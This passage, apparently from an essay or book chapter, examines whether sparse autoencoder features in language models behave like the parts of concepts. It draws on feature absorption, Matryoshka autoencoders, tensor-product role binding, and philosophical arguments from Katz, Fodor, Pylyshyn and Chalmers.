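The main evidence against containment among latents comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of spelling. Spelling is convenient because anyone can check which letter a word begins with. The researchers prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words, and trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word. They then searched Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders released by Google DeepMind, for the latent that best matched each probe.

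One latent seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. Another latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, activated instead. The specific latent therefore activated without the general one, which violates the containment rule.

Chanin and colleagues named this pattern feature absorption and found it in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their count is probably too low, since it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. They also stopped counting at layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt.

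The letter S is part of the word "short" but not of the concept SHORT, so the experiment shows that latents break the containment rule but does not test what the parts of SHORT are. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to meaning, from a small model trained on children's stories. An autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A researcher who labelled this latent "female words" would miss the exceptions unless they tested those names.

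### Why training favours the gap

Chanin and colleagues proved that the penalty on activity encourages absorption. Let the orthogonal unit vectors $p$ and $c$ be the directions of a general feature and a specific one. The specific feature never occurs without the general one, so the activation is either $p$ or $p + c$. Consider two latents that depend on a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption).

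| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| General | $p - \delta c$ | $p$ |
| Specific | $c$ | $c + \delta p$ |

When both features are present, the general latent has strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific one has strength 1. The decoder returns

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is exactly right for any $\delta$. But the total strength is $2 - \delta$, so the penalty is lowest when the general latent is silent. If the general feature occurs in 25% of cases and the specific one in 5%, as in one of their simulations, full absorption lowers the average total from 0.30 to 0.25.

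The saving in the proof is too large because the specific latent's decoder column grows longer as $\delta$ rises. If the column's length is fixed at one, absorption still reduces the total strength when both features are present, but from 2 to about 1.41 instead of 1.

In another simulation, the general feature varied in strength. Its latent had an activation of 1.00 when the feature occurred alone at full strength, but only 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. Counting any activation above zero as presence would make this latent appear to obey the containment rule, so it is better to compare its activation with and without the specific feature.

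Pressure towards sparsity can also remove the specific latents. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this different outcome, in which fruit, apple, banana and pear share one direction. Suppose $k$ kinds of fruit are present, each adding its own component of size $\alpha$ to the shared direction, and every active latent costs a fixed $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$. A single shared latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper when

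$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the shared latent gives the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.375. The formula predicted the value of $\lambda$ at this switch to within 15% in all 30 simulated settings. So a missing latent, whether general or specific, may reflect the penalty on activity rather than anything about the model.

### What nested autoencoders repaired

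Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, to keep general and specific latents together. They put the latents in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each made of the first $m$ latents. Leaving out a minor term, training minimizes

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the activation rebuilt from the first $m$ latents alone. For Gemma 2 2B, they used sizes from 2,048 to 65,536. If the "Lily" latent comes late in the order, the smallest dictionary can't use it. The "female words" latent then has to respond to "Lily" too, or the smallest dictionary will rebuild that activation badly.

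This table compares the design with a standard autoencoder on Gemma, with an average of 40 active latents per token in both.

| Measure | Standard | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in activations explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and another that covered female names without gaps. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the design doesn't guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next, or at different levels of sparsity.

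These results weaken the case against containment but don't establish that containment occurs. In simulations where Bussmann and colleagues knew the true features, the nested design recovered them and the standard one didn't, so the nested design can find a hierarchy that exists. But in a real model, the general latent may respond to "Lily" only because the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct that activation with the latents it has. Whether two latents occur together depends heavily on the autoencoder's training, so a fairer test has to examine the vectors themselves.

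### Silent latents and the vectors that replace them

In the proof, the general latent doesn't fire under full absorption, but the specific latent's decoder column is now $c + p$, so it adds the general direction along with its own. The same thing happened with the "short" latent. Its vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as strong as the main one, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

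Chanin and colleagues also checked that the model uses this component. They set the "short" latent to zero and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. It fell by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. They then removed the S direction from the latent's vector and repeated the test, and the large effect disappeared. The model identifies the first letter of "short" partly through a latent that most people would label "short".

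Containment can therefore fail for latents and hold for vectors. A researcher who wants to know whether "female" is part of "Lily" should ask whether the activation at "Lily" extends along the female direction, whichever latents put it there. If $d_C$ is the decoder column of the "Lily" latent and $p$ is now the female direction found by a probe, the latent supplies this share of the total:

$$\frac{f_C\,(d_C \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}.$$

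Chanin and colleagues suggest a measure of this kind for later layers, where their own test doesn't work.

But finding a colour direction in the vector for "red" isn't enough to show that COLOUR is part of RED. Containment in a vector is easy to find. Chanin and colleagues count any overlap above 0.025 as containment, and random directions in a space as large as Gemma's typically overlap by about 0.02. The vector for "short" also contains much that has nothing to do with being short, including the word's first letter. Their argument depends mostly on the change in the model's answers.

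### Building word meanings from features

The idea that word meanings have parts is much older than autoencoders. In 1963 Jerrold Katz and Jerry Fodor, who later turned against the idea, proposed breaking each sense of a word into atomic concepts, which they represented by theoretical symbols such as (Human) and (Color). In *Atomism and semantics in the philosophy of Jerrold Katz*, Begley describes how Katz compared the result to a chemical formula, which shows both the atoms in a molecule and the bonds between them.

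A sum of features is like a chemical formula that lists a molecule's atoms but not the bonds between them. The formula C₂H₆O, for example, fits both ethyl alcohol, which was Katz's example, and dimethyl ether. Meanings also seem to depend on how their parts are related. Laurence and Margolis report a proposal that PERSUADE includes CAUSE TO BELIEVE. Anyone who understands PERSUADE has to know who does the causing and who ends up with the belief, which a list containing CAUSE and BELIEVE doesn't specify.

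The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1970 that Katz's symbols are just another language, "Markerese", and that translating English into it doesn't explain when a sentence would be true. Katz answered that the symbols belong to a theory that interprets them, as chemistry interprets its formulas. Lewis's objection also applies to a list of feature labels. Someone who says that "king" consists of "royal" and "masculine" still has to explain what makes one feature mean "royal".

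Grindrod calls the modern version the feature composition view. It holds that word meanings in a language model are made of features, each present to some degree. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose features such as "ferocious" and "large" and gain "cuddly" and "soft". An autoencoder rebuilds activations by adding features together, which may seem to prove the view by showing that features are parts of the activations.

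Grindrod replies with an analogy. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many strips will be identical, so the same strip can help to rebuild many words. Words that share a strip have something in common, but it comes from the font and the position of the cuts and has nothing to do with what the words mean.

The analogy refutes the argument from reconstruction, and the results for autoencoders trained on random networks also count against it. But unlike strips of paper, many features respond to recognizable subjects, which Grindrod accepts as a point in the view's favour, and removing some of them has specific effects, as it did with the S component of "short". Neither advantage proves that features are parts of meanings.

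### "Growing" in *Moby Dick*

Grindrod examines a word's features using those published for Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model. In the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from near the start of *Moby Dick*, only four features were noticeably active at "growing". Their activations are reported as percentages of each feature's own maximum.

| Feature, as labelled by people | Strength |
|---|---|
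| "grow" or "grown" | 45% |
| Words predicting "me", "myself" or "I" (label uncertain) | 15% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical verbs, or verbs related to the human body | 8% |

Grindrod chose this example because it is unusually clean, and most words activate more features. The four features describe the word's role in the passage fairly well. Two mark it as a form of "grow" ending in "-ing", and the other two fit a verb about the narrator's body. But this isn't the kind of decomposition Katz wanted, because the "grow" feature seems to supply nearly all of the word's core meaning.

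This reading is reasonable, with two qualifications. The percentages don't show how much each feature contributes to the vector, because the features have different maximums. The "grow" feature may also have structure of its own. According to its automatic label, it responds weakly to "rise" and "expand", as we would expect if its direction had a component for increasing that all three words share. An inactive or missing "increase" latent wouldn't rule this out, for the same reason that the inactive S latent didn't.

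The fourth feature also needs a different explanation from the one Grindrod gives. Its strongest examples include phrases such as "his knees flexed", and Grindrod suggests that it responds to verbs used with body parts. But the model processes text from left to right, so it hasn't reached "mouth" when it processes "growing". The feature may respond to something earlier in the sentence, or to verbs that often have a body part nearby.

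It is doubtful that any of this carries over to larger models. In a one-layer model, the neurons the autoencoder describes feed directly into next-token prediction. A "grow" feature only has to help predict what follows "grow", and there is no later layer that could use a separate feature for increasing. Larger models have many layers in which to build and reuse such parts. The example shows that features can describe a word without decomposing its meaning, but not that they always do.

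### Do the other objections succeed?

Grindrod also drew a random sample of 25 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. It included features for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, and military campaigns. Few look like building blocks for other meanings. This is better evidence than the *Moby Dick* example because the model is much deeper, but the sample is very small. If 1% of features represented basic meanings, a random sample of 25 would contain none 78% of the time. Features for basic meanings should also be active on many different words, so it would be better to take a few hundred words and list the features that recur among them.

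Some features concern grammar, spelling or the model's own behaviour, and interference makes it hard to separate a word's real features from noise. Grindrod doesn't treat either problem as decisive, which seems right. A model has to represent grammar and meaning in the same vectors, and a defender of the view can set the grammatical features aside.

The number of features is a more serious problem. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 34 million latents, far more than the number of words in English, and training a dictionary of that size does not favor a small set of basic meanings. The dictionary might still contain those meanings, since general and specific features can both reappear in large dictionaries, but a defender of the view would then need a way to pick them out.

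Grindrod's last objections are that autoencoders absorb general features, as with "Lily", and learn latents for combinations such as "blue square". Both are good reasons not to treat latents as the parts of meanings, but they are weaker objections to the idea that the model's own vectors have parts, because the "Lily" latent can replace the "female words" latent only by adding the female direction itself. Grindrod also looked at 25 latents from a Matryoshka autoencoder, whose nested design made latents more general but did not make them look like basic meanings. The most general group included latents for forms of "to be" and mathematical notation, but also one for errors in a particular way of compiling code.

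Grindrod concludes that the feature composition view isn't currently plausible, and prefers a holistic account based on similarities between words. Grindrod's assessment of the feature composition view is well supported for latents. Whether vectors have meaningful parts remains open, and one of Fodor's objections suggests a way to investigate it.

### What is left of RED without COLOUR?

If we take UNMARRIED away from BACHELOR, we are left with ADULT MAN, which is a good concept. Fodor asked what is left if we take COLOUR away from RED. The remainder has to be whatever distinguishes red from the other colours, but it is hard to imagine something that has this quality and isn't coloured. And if the remainder applies to exactly the red things, COLOUR adds nothing to it. Fodor called this the residuum problem, and thought it also arose when we take ANIMAL away from DOG.

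The problem also affects theories that offer only partial definitions. Laurence and Margolis discuss linguists who hold that RED includes COLOUR as a necessary condition but don't claim to define RED completely. Unless these linguists complete the definition, they can't explain why RED applies to red things and not to blue ones, but if they do complete it, they face the same problems as the classical theory.

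Vectors, by contrast, can always be subtracted. If "colour" is (1, 0, 0), "red" is (1, 1, 0) and "blue" is (1, 0, 1), then subtracting "colour" from "red" leaves (0, 1, 0). This doesn't yet show that the remainder means anything. The best-known example of vector arithmetic, a 2013 finding that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen", leaves this question open because "woman" is added before anyone has to interpret "king" minus "man" by itself.

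Chanin and colleagues' proof provides a closer comparison. Subtracting the general direction $p$ from the absorbed vector $c + p$ leaves $c$. By assumption, $c$ never occurs without $p$, just as nothing is red without being coloured. Yet $c$ has its own direction, and its presence is enough to identify the specific feature. So a network can have the kind of remainder that Fodor found puzzling. This remainder needn't match any English word or have parts, and it could be an atom that red things reliably activate.

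Fodor would still be right that "colour" is redundant for deciding whether a text concerns red, but it could be useful for other purposes. To complete the sentence "My favourite colour is", a later layer could use one direction shared by all colour words instead of learning a separate rule for each.

Differences in a feature's strength are harder to explain. Grindrod asks what "king" would mean with its "royal" feature at half strength. A researcher can halve the feature's value, but the result may have no meaning in the model, as Gupta and colleagues found for points between the days of the week.

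An experiment could show whether COLOUR is part of RED in a given model. A researcher would subtract the colour direction from the activation at "red" and, in a separate control run, subtract a random direction of the same length. They would then ask the model some questions that depend on red being a colour, and others that depend on its being red in particular, such as which traffic light means stop. If the model fails on both kinds but does well in the control run, RED depends on COLOUR, as the containment model predicts. If it fails only on the first kind, the rest of the activation is enough to represent RED. COLOUR would then always accompany RED in ordinary text without being one of its parts.

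## Testing how features combine when words combine

It is debatable whether RED contains COLOUR, but almost everyone accepts that BLACK CAT contains BLACK and CAT. Someone who understands those two concepts can immediately understand the combination, even if they have never encountered a black cat. The arrangement of the parts also matters, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same words to describe different events. If features work like concepts, familiar features should be able to form new combinations, and the meaning of each combination should depend on how its features are arranged.

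### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks can't explain how thoughts combine. Their main evidence was systematicity, which means that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. Anybody who can think that a dog bit a man can also think that a man bit a dog. This is easy to explain if thoughts resemble sentences, because the same parts and rule of combination produce both thoughts.

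They compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one of the form "P and Q" appears, it writes P. A single rule covers every such expression, however long, because "A and B" contains "A" as a part. The second machine is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". Only the label of the first node has parts, and the network would behave the same way under any other label. A network could also have this connection while lacking the one from "C and D" to "C".

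A latent labelled "black cat" could be like that node, with a two-word label but no part that corresponds to either word. Spreading a representation over many neurons doesn't by itself give it constituents. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, something has constituents only if its parts have meanings of their own, and the thousands of numbers in an activation needn't each mean something.

### Binding words to roles

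Adding up word vectors can't distinguish the two sentences about biting. If "dog" is (2, 1) and "man" is (−1, 2), their sum is (1, 3) in either order. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed attaching each word to a role before adding. Roles are vectors too, and here the biter is (1, 1) and the bitten is (1, −1). To bind a word to a role, one multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second, which gives a small table called a tensor product. Adding the two tables for "dog bites man" gives

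$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{dog as biter}} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}}_{\text{man as bitten}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For "man bites dog", the same steps give

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is the plain sum, (1, 3), in both tables. The second column has opposite signs in the two tables, and this difference records who bit whom.

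A network can also recover the words. Averaging the two columns of the first table gives (2, 1), the vector for "dog", so the dog is the biter. Half the difference between the columns gives (−1, 2), the vector for "man", so the man is the one bitten. The same two operations work for any pair of words. With more roles, there is always an operation that recovers the word in each role, provided that no role vector is a linear combination of the others. A network that used this scheme could represent both sentences with the same word and role vectors, and systematicity seems to require this kind of reuse.

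### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) rejected this reply in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*. The word "dog" is on the page when someone writes "dog bites man", but a network that holds the table above holds only four numbers, and neither column is (2, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin argued that because the network holds only the total, the constituents aren't really present and can't cause anything, even though a mathematician can work out what they would be.

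They also argued that if systematicity is a law of thought, a theory has to explain why it must hold. An example of a network that happens to be systematic would not be enough. Hadley, a computer scientist who examined the dispute, says their argument rests on a principle of nomological necessity. If they are right, Hadley doubts that any connectionist system of the time would do better than Smolensky's.

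The objection about presence assumes a strict form of the containment model, in which a part must exist separately inside the whole, as a letter does in a word. Not everything with parts meets this condition. When a piano plays two notes together, the air pressure at any moment is a single number, the sum of two waves. Neither note exists separately in that sum, yet a string tuned to one of them will vibrate. Similarly, a later layer of a network can respond to the biter alone if its weights average the two columns.

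The objection is still partly right, because a sum doesn't determine its parts. The table for "dog bites man" could equally be the word (1, 3) bound to the role (1, 0) plus the word (3, −1) bound to the role (0, 1). Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer "dog" and "man" to those words, but how the rest of the network uses the table could settle the matter. If changing the "dog" component to "cat" makes the network act as though a cat did the biting, the component has the causal role that Fodor and McLaughlin said it lacked.

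The demand for necessity is harder to meet, since a network could presumably learn to represent "dog bites man" without "man bites dog". But a programmer could also give the tape machine a rule that works only for "A and B", so having symbols with parts doesn't guarantee systematicity either. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Either a network fails to explain systematicity, or it does so by implementing a language of thought and so offers no alternative to one. This dilemma matters much less to someone reading features than to a theorist of the human mind, because the person reading features would be glad to find a language of thought in a network and wants to know how to look for it.

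### What an adjective does to a noun's latents

The simplest hypothesis is that latents combine by pooling. If "yellow" activates some latents and "shovel" activates others, then "yellow shovel" should activate both groups. As Bolik and colleagues put it, a shovel shouldn't become less of a shovel because it is yellow. They tested this hypothesis in the same study that compared sets of latents with human typicality ratings.

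They built 200 sequences of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and adding adjectives in front of it until there were five, mostly adjectives of colour, size, condition and the like. They put each phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Let $S_0$ be the set for the noun alone and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives. The lost-latent rate is the share of the original latents that are no longer active:

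$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

If "shovel" alone activates ten latents, and "yellow shovel" activates six of them along with five new ones, the rate is 0.4, because four of the original ten are no longer active. The new latents don't affect the rate. Under the pooling hypothesis, it should be close to zero.

The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It was lower in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in later ones, even with only one adjective. Using five adjectives instead of one raised it by roughly 20 percentage points. When Bolik and colleagues compared each phrase with the one before it, the first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

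Bolik and colleagues also applied the same autoencoder to the activations of all the preceding layers. Between 50% and 80% of the latents lost in the middle layers of the Gemma models and GPT-2 had been active at some earlier layer, in most Gemma models usually on the noun itself. The model may therefore have already used the information that the lost latents carried.

### Toy models where sets do add up

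Autoencoders don't always behave this way. Bolik and colleagues also trained some on artificial activations made by adding known feature directions. They then compared the latents for two features together with the combined latents for each feature alone. The overlap was mostly between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. It remained high with 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions as long as the autoencoder was wide enough, sometimes even with fewer latents than features. The overlap was much lower for very narrow autoencoders.

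The contrast suggests that "yellow shovel" isn't just "yellow" plus "shovel" inside a language model. But the toy activations were also easier in other ways, because their features occurred independently and always at the same strength. In real text, some features almost never occur without certain others. Chanin and colleagues proved that under this condition an autoencoder lowers its penalty by keeping a general latent from firing. A fairer toy model would still add features together, but some would depend on others and their strengths would vary.

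### A fault in the autoencoder or a change in meaning

Sometimes an adjective should switch off latents that the noun activates. A toy lion isn't an animal and isn't dangerous, so a model that kept every "lion" latent active would misrepresent it. Even an adjective that describes an object's condition can remove a property, since a broken shovel may be useless for digging. If latents switch off because the object has lost such properties, we should be able to predict from the adjective which ones will.

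| Phrase | Effect on the noun's meaning | Latents that should go silent |
|---|---|---|
| yellow shovel | adds a colour | none |
| broken shovel | adds a condition, removes a use | those for digging |
| toy lion | removes membership of the kind | those for animals and danger |

If the autoencoder causes the loss, "yellow shovel" should lose about as many latents as "toy lion", and the lost latents should have little to do with the adjective. Bolik and colleagues didn't make this comparison, but they found that automatic labels described the lost latents slightly less well than those that stayed active.

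Colour and size adjectives rarely cancel much of what a noun implies, so it is hard to believe that a shovel loses half its properties when it is described as yellow. Some of the loss probably comes from grammar. The noun directly follows "a" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for nouns that follow an article would stop activating even if the model represented shovels in the same way. This would also help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect. A researcher could measure the effect of grammar by putting a word that adds almost no meaning before the noun, as in "This is a certain shovel", and subtracting the resulting loss from the loss caused by "yellow".

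Counting latents as either on or off exaggerates the loss too, because a latent that falls from just above its threshold to just below it counts as completely lost. And an autoencoder with a fixed number of active latents has to drop some whenever it adds others. If that number is 32 and "yellow" adds eight new latents, at least eight old ones must turn off, whatever the phrase means.

Bolik and colleagues considered two other faults, one of which is interference, where new directions happen to cancel the reading of an old one. They added up to 2,000 random latent directions to a noun's activation, scaled so that the addition was as long as the activation. In the Gemma models, this caused losses similar to those from real adjectives in some early and middle layers, but it didn't reproduce the greater loss that real adjectives cause in deeper layers. Interference is therefore at most part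 of the explanation.

The other is feature absorption. Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the Gemma autoencoders use the nested Matryoshka design, which reduces absorption, yet they lost latents much as the other autoencoders did. This is some evidence, but the other autoencoders were trained on different language models, so the comparison changes both the autoencoder design and the language model.

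Bolik and colleagues also looked at the lost latents' readings before the threshold was applied. On the noun, about 80% of those that had been active earlier had readings near zero, at least in the smallest Gemma model, and few were strongly negative. They take this to mean that the model removed the latents rather than suppressing them. However, full absorption would also produce a reading of zero, as in Chanin and colleagues' proof, even though the activation still fully contains the general direction. A more informative test would measure whether the noun's activation still extends along the lost latents' directions, and whether the model can still answer questions that depend on them. Until then, the experiment is good evidence against treating a set of latents as a list of a thing's properties, but only weak evidence that the model itself doesn't add properties together.

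### Latents as words in roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, returned to Smolensky's idea in August 2026. They propose that an activation $h$ has the form

$$h = W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where each $f_i$ is the vector for a word, called a filler, and $r_i$ is the vector for its role. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the multiplication that produced the tables above, "vec" writes a table's entries as one long list, $W$ is a learned matrix that converts the list into an activation, and $b$ is a fixed offset.

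The formula helps explain why activations look like sums of feature directions. Each pairing of a word with a role adds a fixed direction, $W\,\mathrm{vec}(f_i \otimes r_i)$. A researcher who didn't know about roles would find one direction for "actor as subject" and another for "actor as object", and might never notice that both come from the same word vector.

We can then construct a latent for a word in a role in three steps. The first reverses $W$, as far as possible, to recover the table. The second extracts the vector for whichever word occupies the role, as averaging the columns did for the biter. The third takes the dot product of that vector with the vector for the latent's word. In the earlier example, a latent for "dog as biter" extracts (2, 1) from "dog bites man", and its dot product with "dog" is 5. From "man bites dog" it extracts (−1, 2), and the dot product is 0. All three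 steps are linear, so together they amount to one dot product with the activation plus a constant, which is what an autoencoder's encoder computes before applying ReLU.

Zhang and McCoy tested the formula on small networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers, and on larger models given sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician". They generated 29,645 such sentences from 77 occupations and five verbs. For three language models, they used the final-layer activation at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. The formula accounted for 64–74% of the variation in these activations, and for at least 90% in three embedding models.

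They then built an autoencoder directly from the formula, with one latent for each of the 159 word-role pairs, and compared it with ordinary autoencoders trained on the same activations. "Quality" in this table is the chance that a latent is more active on a sentence containing its pair than on one without it.

| Model | Variation explained: trained | Variation explained: built | Quality: trained | Quality: built |
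|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 94% | 95% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 98% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 98% | 98% | 99.9% |

The quality scores are impressive for latents that nobody trained as an autoencoder. The figures for variation explained are less informative. For Qwen3-8B, the formula accounts for only 71% of the variation, but the autoencoder built from it accounts for 99%. In the formula, a word either fills a role or doesn't. Latents can also vary in strength, which seems to let the autoencoder reconstruct differences between sentences that the formula doesn't predict.

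### Does the model use the bindings?

To test whether the bindings affect language models' answers, Zhang and McCoy had models complete "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which they normally complete with "actor". In a standard patching experiment, a researcher runs the same text with "linguist" as the subject, copies one activation from that run into the original, and measures how far the answer moves towards "linguist". Zhang and McCoy instead computed that activation from the formula by replacing "actor" with "linguist" in the subject role, so they didn't need the second run. Across all layers and positions, the effects of the computed and copied activations correlated above 0.999.

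So changing one binding can have the right effect on behaviour, which counts against the claim that the constituents of a vector can't cause anything. But it doesn't show that the model stores words and roles separately. Swapping "actor as subject" for "linguist as subject" would work just as well if they were unrelated features with no shared structure.

In a different experiment, Zhang and McCoy refitted the formula for the embedding models, leaving out every sentence with certain words in certain roles. For instance, "professor" appeared as the object but never as the subject. If "professor as subject" were an independent feature, nothing in the remaining sentences would indicate its direction. But the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in sentences with an omitted word-role pair, compared with 97% in other new sentences. For the small networks, replacing the real activation with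 the one the formula computed still led to the right output 94% of the time on average.

This is their best evidence for shared word vectors, but it has two limitations. Most of the test sentences had only one missing pair, so much of the formula's score could have come from the other two words. The pairs were also missing only from the data used to fit the formula. The embedding models had surely encountered professors as subjects during their own training. So the result is about how these models arrange what they have learned. It doesn't show that they could understand a combination that was new to them, an ability closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity.

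The evidence for the account is also narrow. Every sentence had the same frame, and Zhang and McCoy chose the roles by hand. Ordinary language is much less uniform. In "the dog that bit the man chased the cat", the dog has two roles at once, one of them inside a clause that describes it. Smolensky's method can in principle handle such cases by binding whole tables to further roles, but these experiments don't test that. Zhang and McCoy also admit that they have no principled explanation for why reversing $W$ works so well. In the small networks, it recovers a table of 4,096 entries from an activation with only 256.

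### What a list of active features leaves out

Interpretability researchers often summarize what a model is processing by listing its active features. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that if KILL and HUMANS are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Adding NOT to the list wouldn't always help, because "kill weeds, not humans" and "kill humans, not weeds" would still produce the same list. The list also wouldn't distinguish a goal from a belief about somebody else's goal.

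A list can include some of this information if it has latents for words in roles, as in Zhang and McCoy's construction. With 50,000 words and 20 roles, that would take a million latents, far fewer than the 34 million in Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder. But nested clauses multiply the roles, and a latent for a pair that hardly ever occurs would do little to reduce an autoencoder's training loss. Even a complete list would not show that "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" involve the same animal, unless someone compared the two latents' directions.

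Making a separate list for each position in the text preserves the order of the words, but word order alone doesn't determine who did what to whom. In "The man was bitten by the dog," the man comes first even though the dog did the biting.

Chalmers describes a more direct approach, which is to look for the binding itself. One team trained probes to find the names and countries mentioned in a text. Another probe determined which name went with which country, using an earlier finding that a model gives bound items matching values within a particular subspace. Together the probes could identify that Greg lives in Italy, which a list of the people and countries mentioned could not show. The method works only for kinds of fact chosen in advance. Chalmers suggests combining it with an autoencoder's open-ended list of features, but nobody has done so yet. A first step would be to run an autoencoder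 on pairs like "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" and check whether the latents at the end of the sentence differ. If they don't, but the model can still correctly identify who was bitten, the information must be somewhere that the list doesn't cover.

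## Testing whether features get their content from their links

A list of active features also leaves out which features affect which. On the inferential model that Laurence and Margolis describe, such links can be part of a concept's structure. COLOUR can be part of RED's structure even when nobody is thinking about colour in general, because the link is a disposition to infer one from the other, and a disposition can exist without being used, just as sugar is soluble even when dry.

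A "colour" feature that is silent at the word "red" would therefore count against the containment model but not against the inferential one. To test the inferential model, a researcher needs prompts in which the question of colour comes up, such as one asking what a black-and-white photograph of a red coat would fail to show. The researcher can then measure

$$\text{effect} = \text{average } f_{\text{colour}} \text{ with } f_{\text{red}} \text{ at its usual strength} - \text{average } f_{\text{colour}} \text{ with } f_{\text{red}} \text{ at zero}.$$

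If the effect is large in these prompts and close to zero in others, the model has something like a disposition that the context triggers.

Conceptual role semantics makes the stronger claim that a concept's links fix what it means, which someone can reject while accepting that the links exist. Suppose that further training removed the links between the "bird" and "eggs" features but the "bird" feature still responded to birds. An atomist would say that the feature's content was the same, and a conceptual role theorist would say that it had changed. Both would predict the same activations, so measuring links can't settle the dispute on its own. Conceptual role semantics has an advantage with words such as "unless", "of" and "quickly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) notes that causal theories handle these words badly, since nothing in the world corresponds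 to "unless" in the way that cats correspond to "cat".

### From Dallas to Austin

Attribution graphs, such as the one that traced the preeclampsia diagnosis, show the links between features most clearly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or it might have memorized the answer from similar sentences.

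Lindsey and colleagues built a more readable partial copy of the model. They replaced the small networks that transform each position with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts those networks' outputs using 30 million features. They kept the original model's attention patterns for the prompt and put the transcoder's errors into "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. In the resulting graph, each node is an active feature or an error, and each connection is the effect of one node on another. They then removed the weak nodes and connections and grouped related features by hand, so that several features for Texas became a single "Texas" node.

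In the simplified graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital", a group of features that makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin".

The graph describes the copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They suppressed one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

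The researchers also replaced the middle step. They took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, then ran the Dallas prompt with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" features switched on. The model output "Sacramento". When they swapped in places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into a mechanism for states.

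These tests are good evidence that the model reaches its answer through Texas on this prompt, though Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that works alongside this two-step route. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes. So the Dallas case shows that such chains exist in a language model, but gives little idea of how common they are.

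### When a link is an inference

A causal link between two features may be only an association rather than an inference. Thinking of salt can make someone think of pepper, but nobody infers pepper from salt. Replacing the first item doesn't show which kind of link it is, because someone who merely associates salt with pepper and bread with butter will also switch from "pepper" to "butter" if we replace salt with bread.

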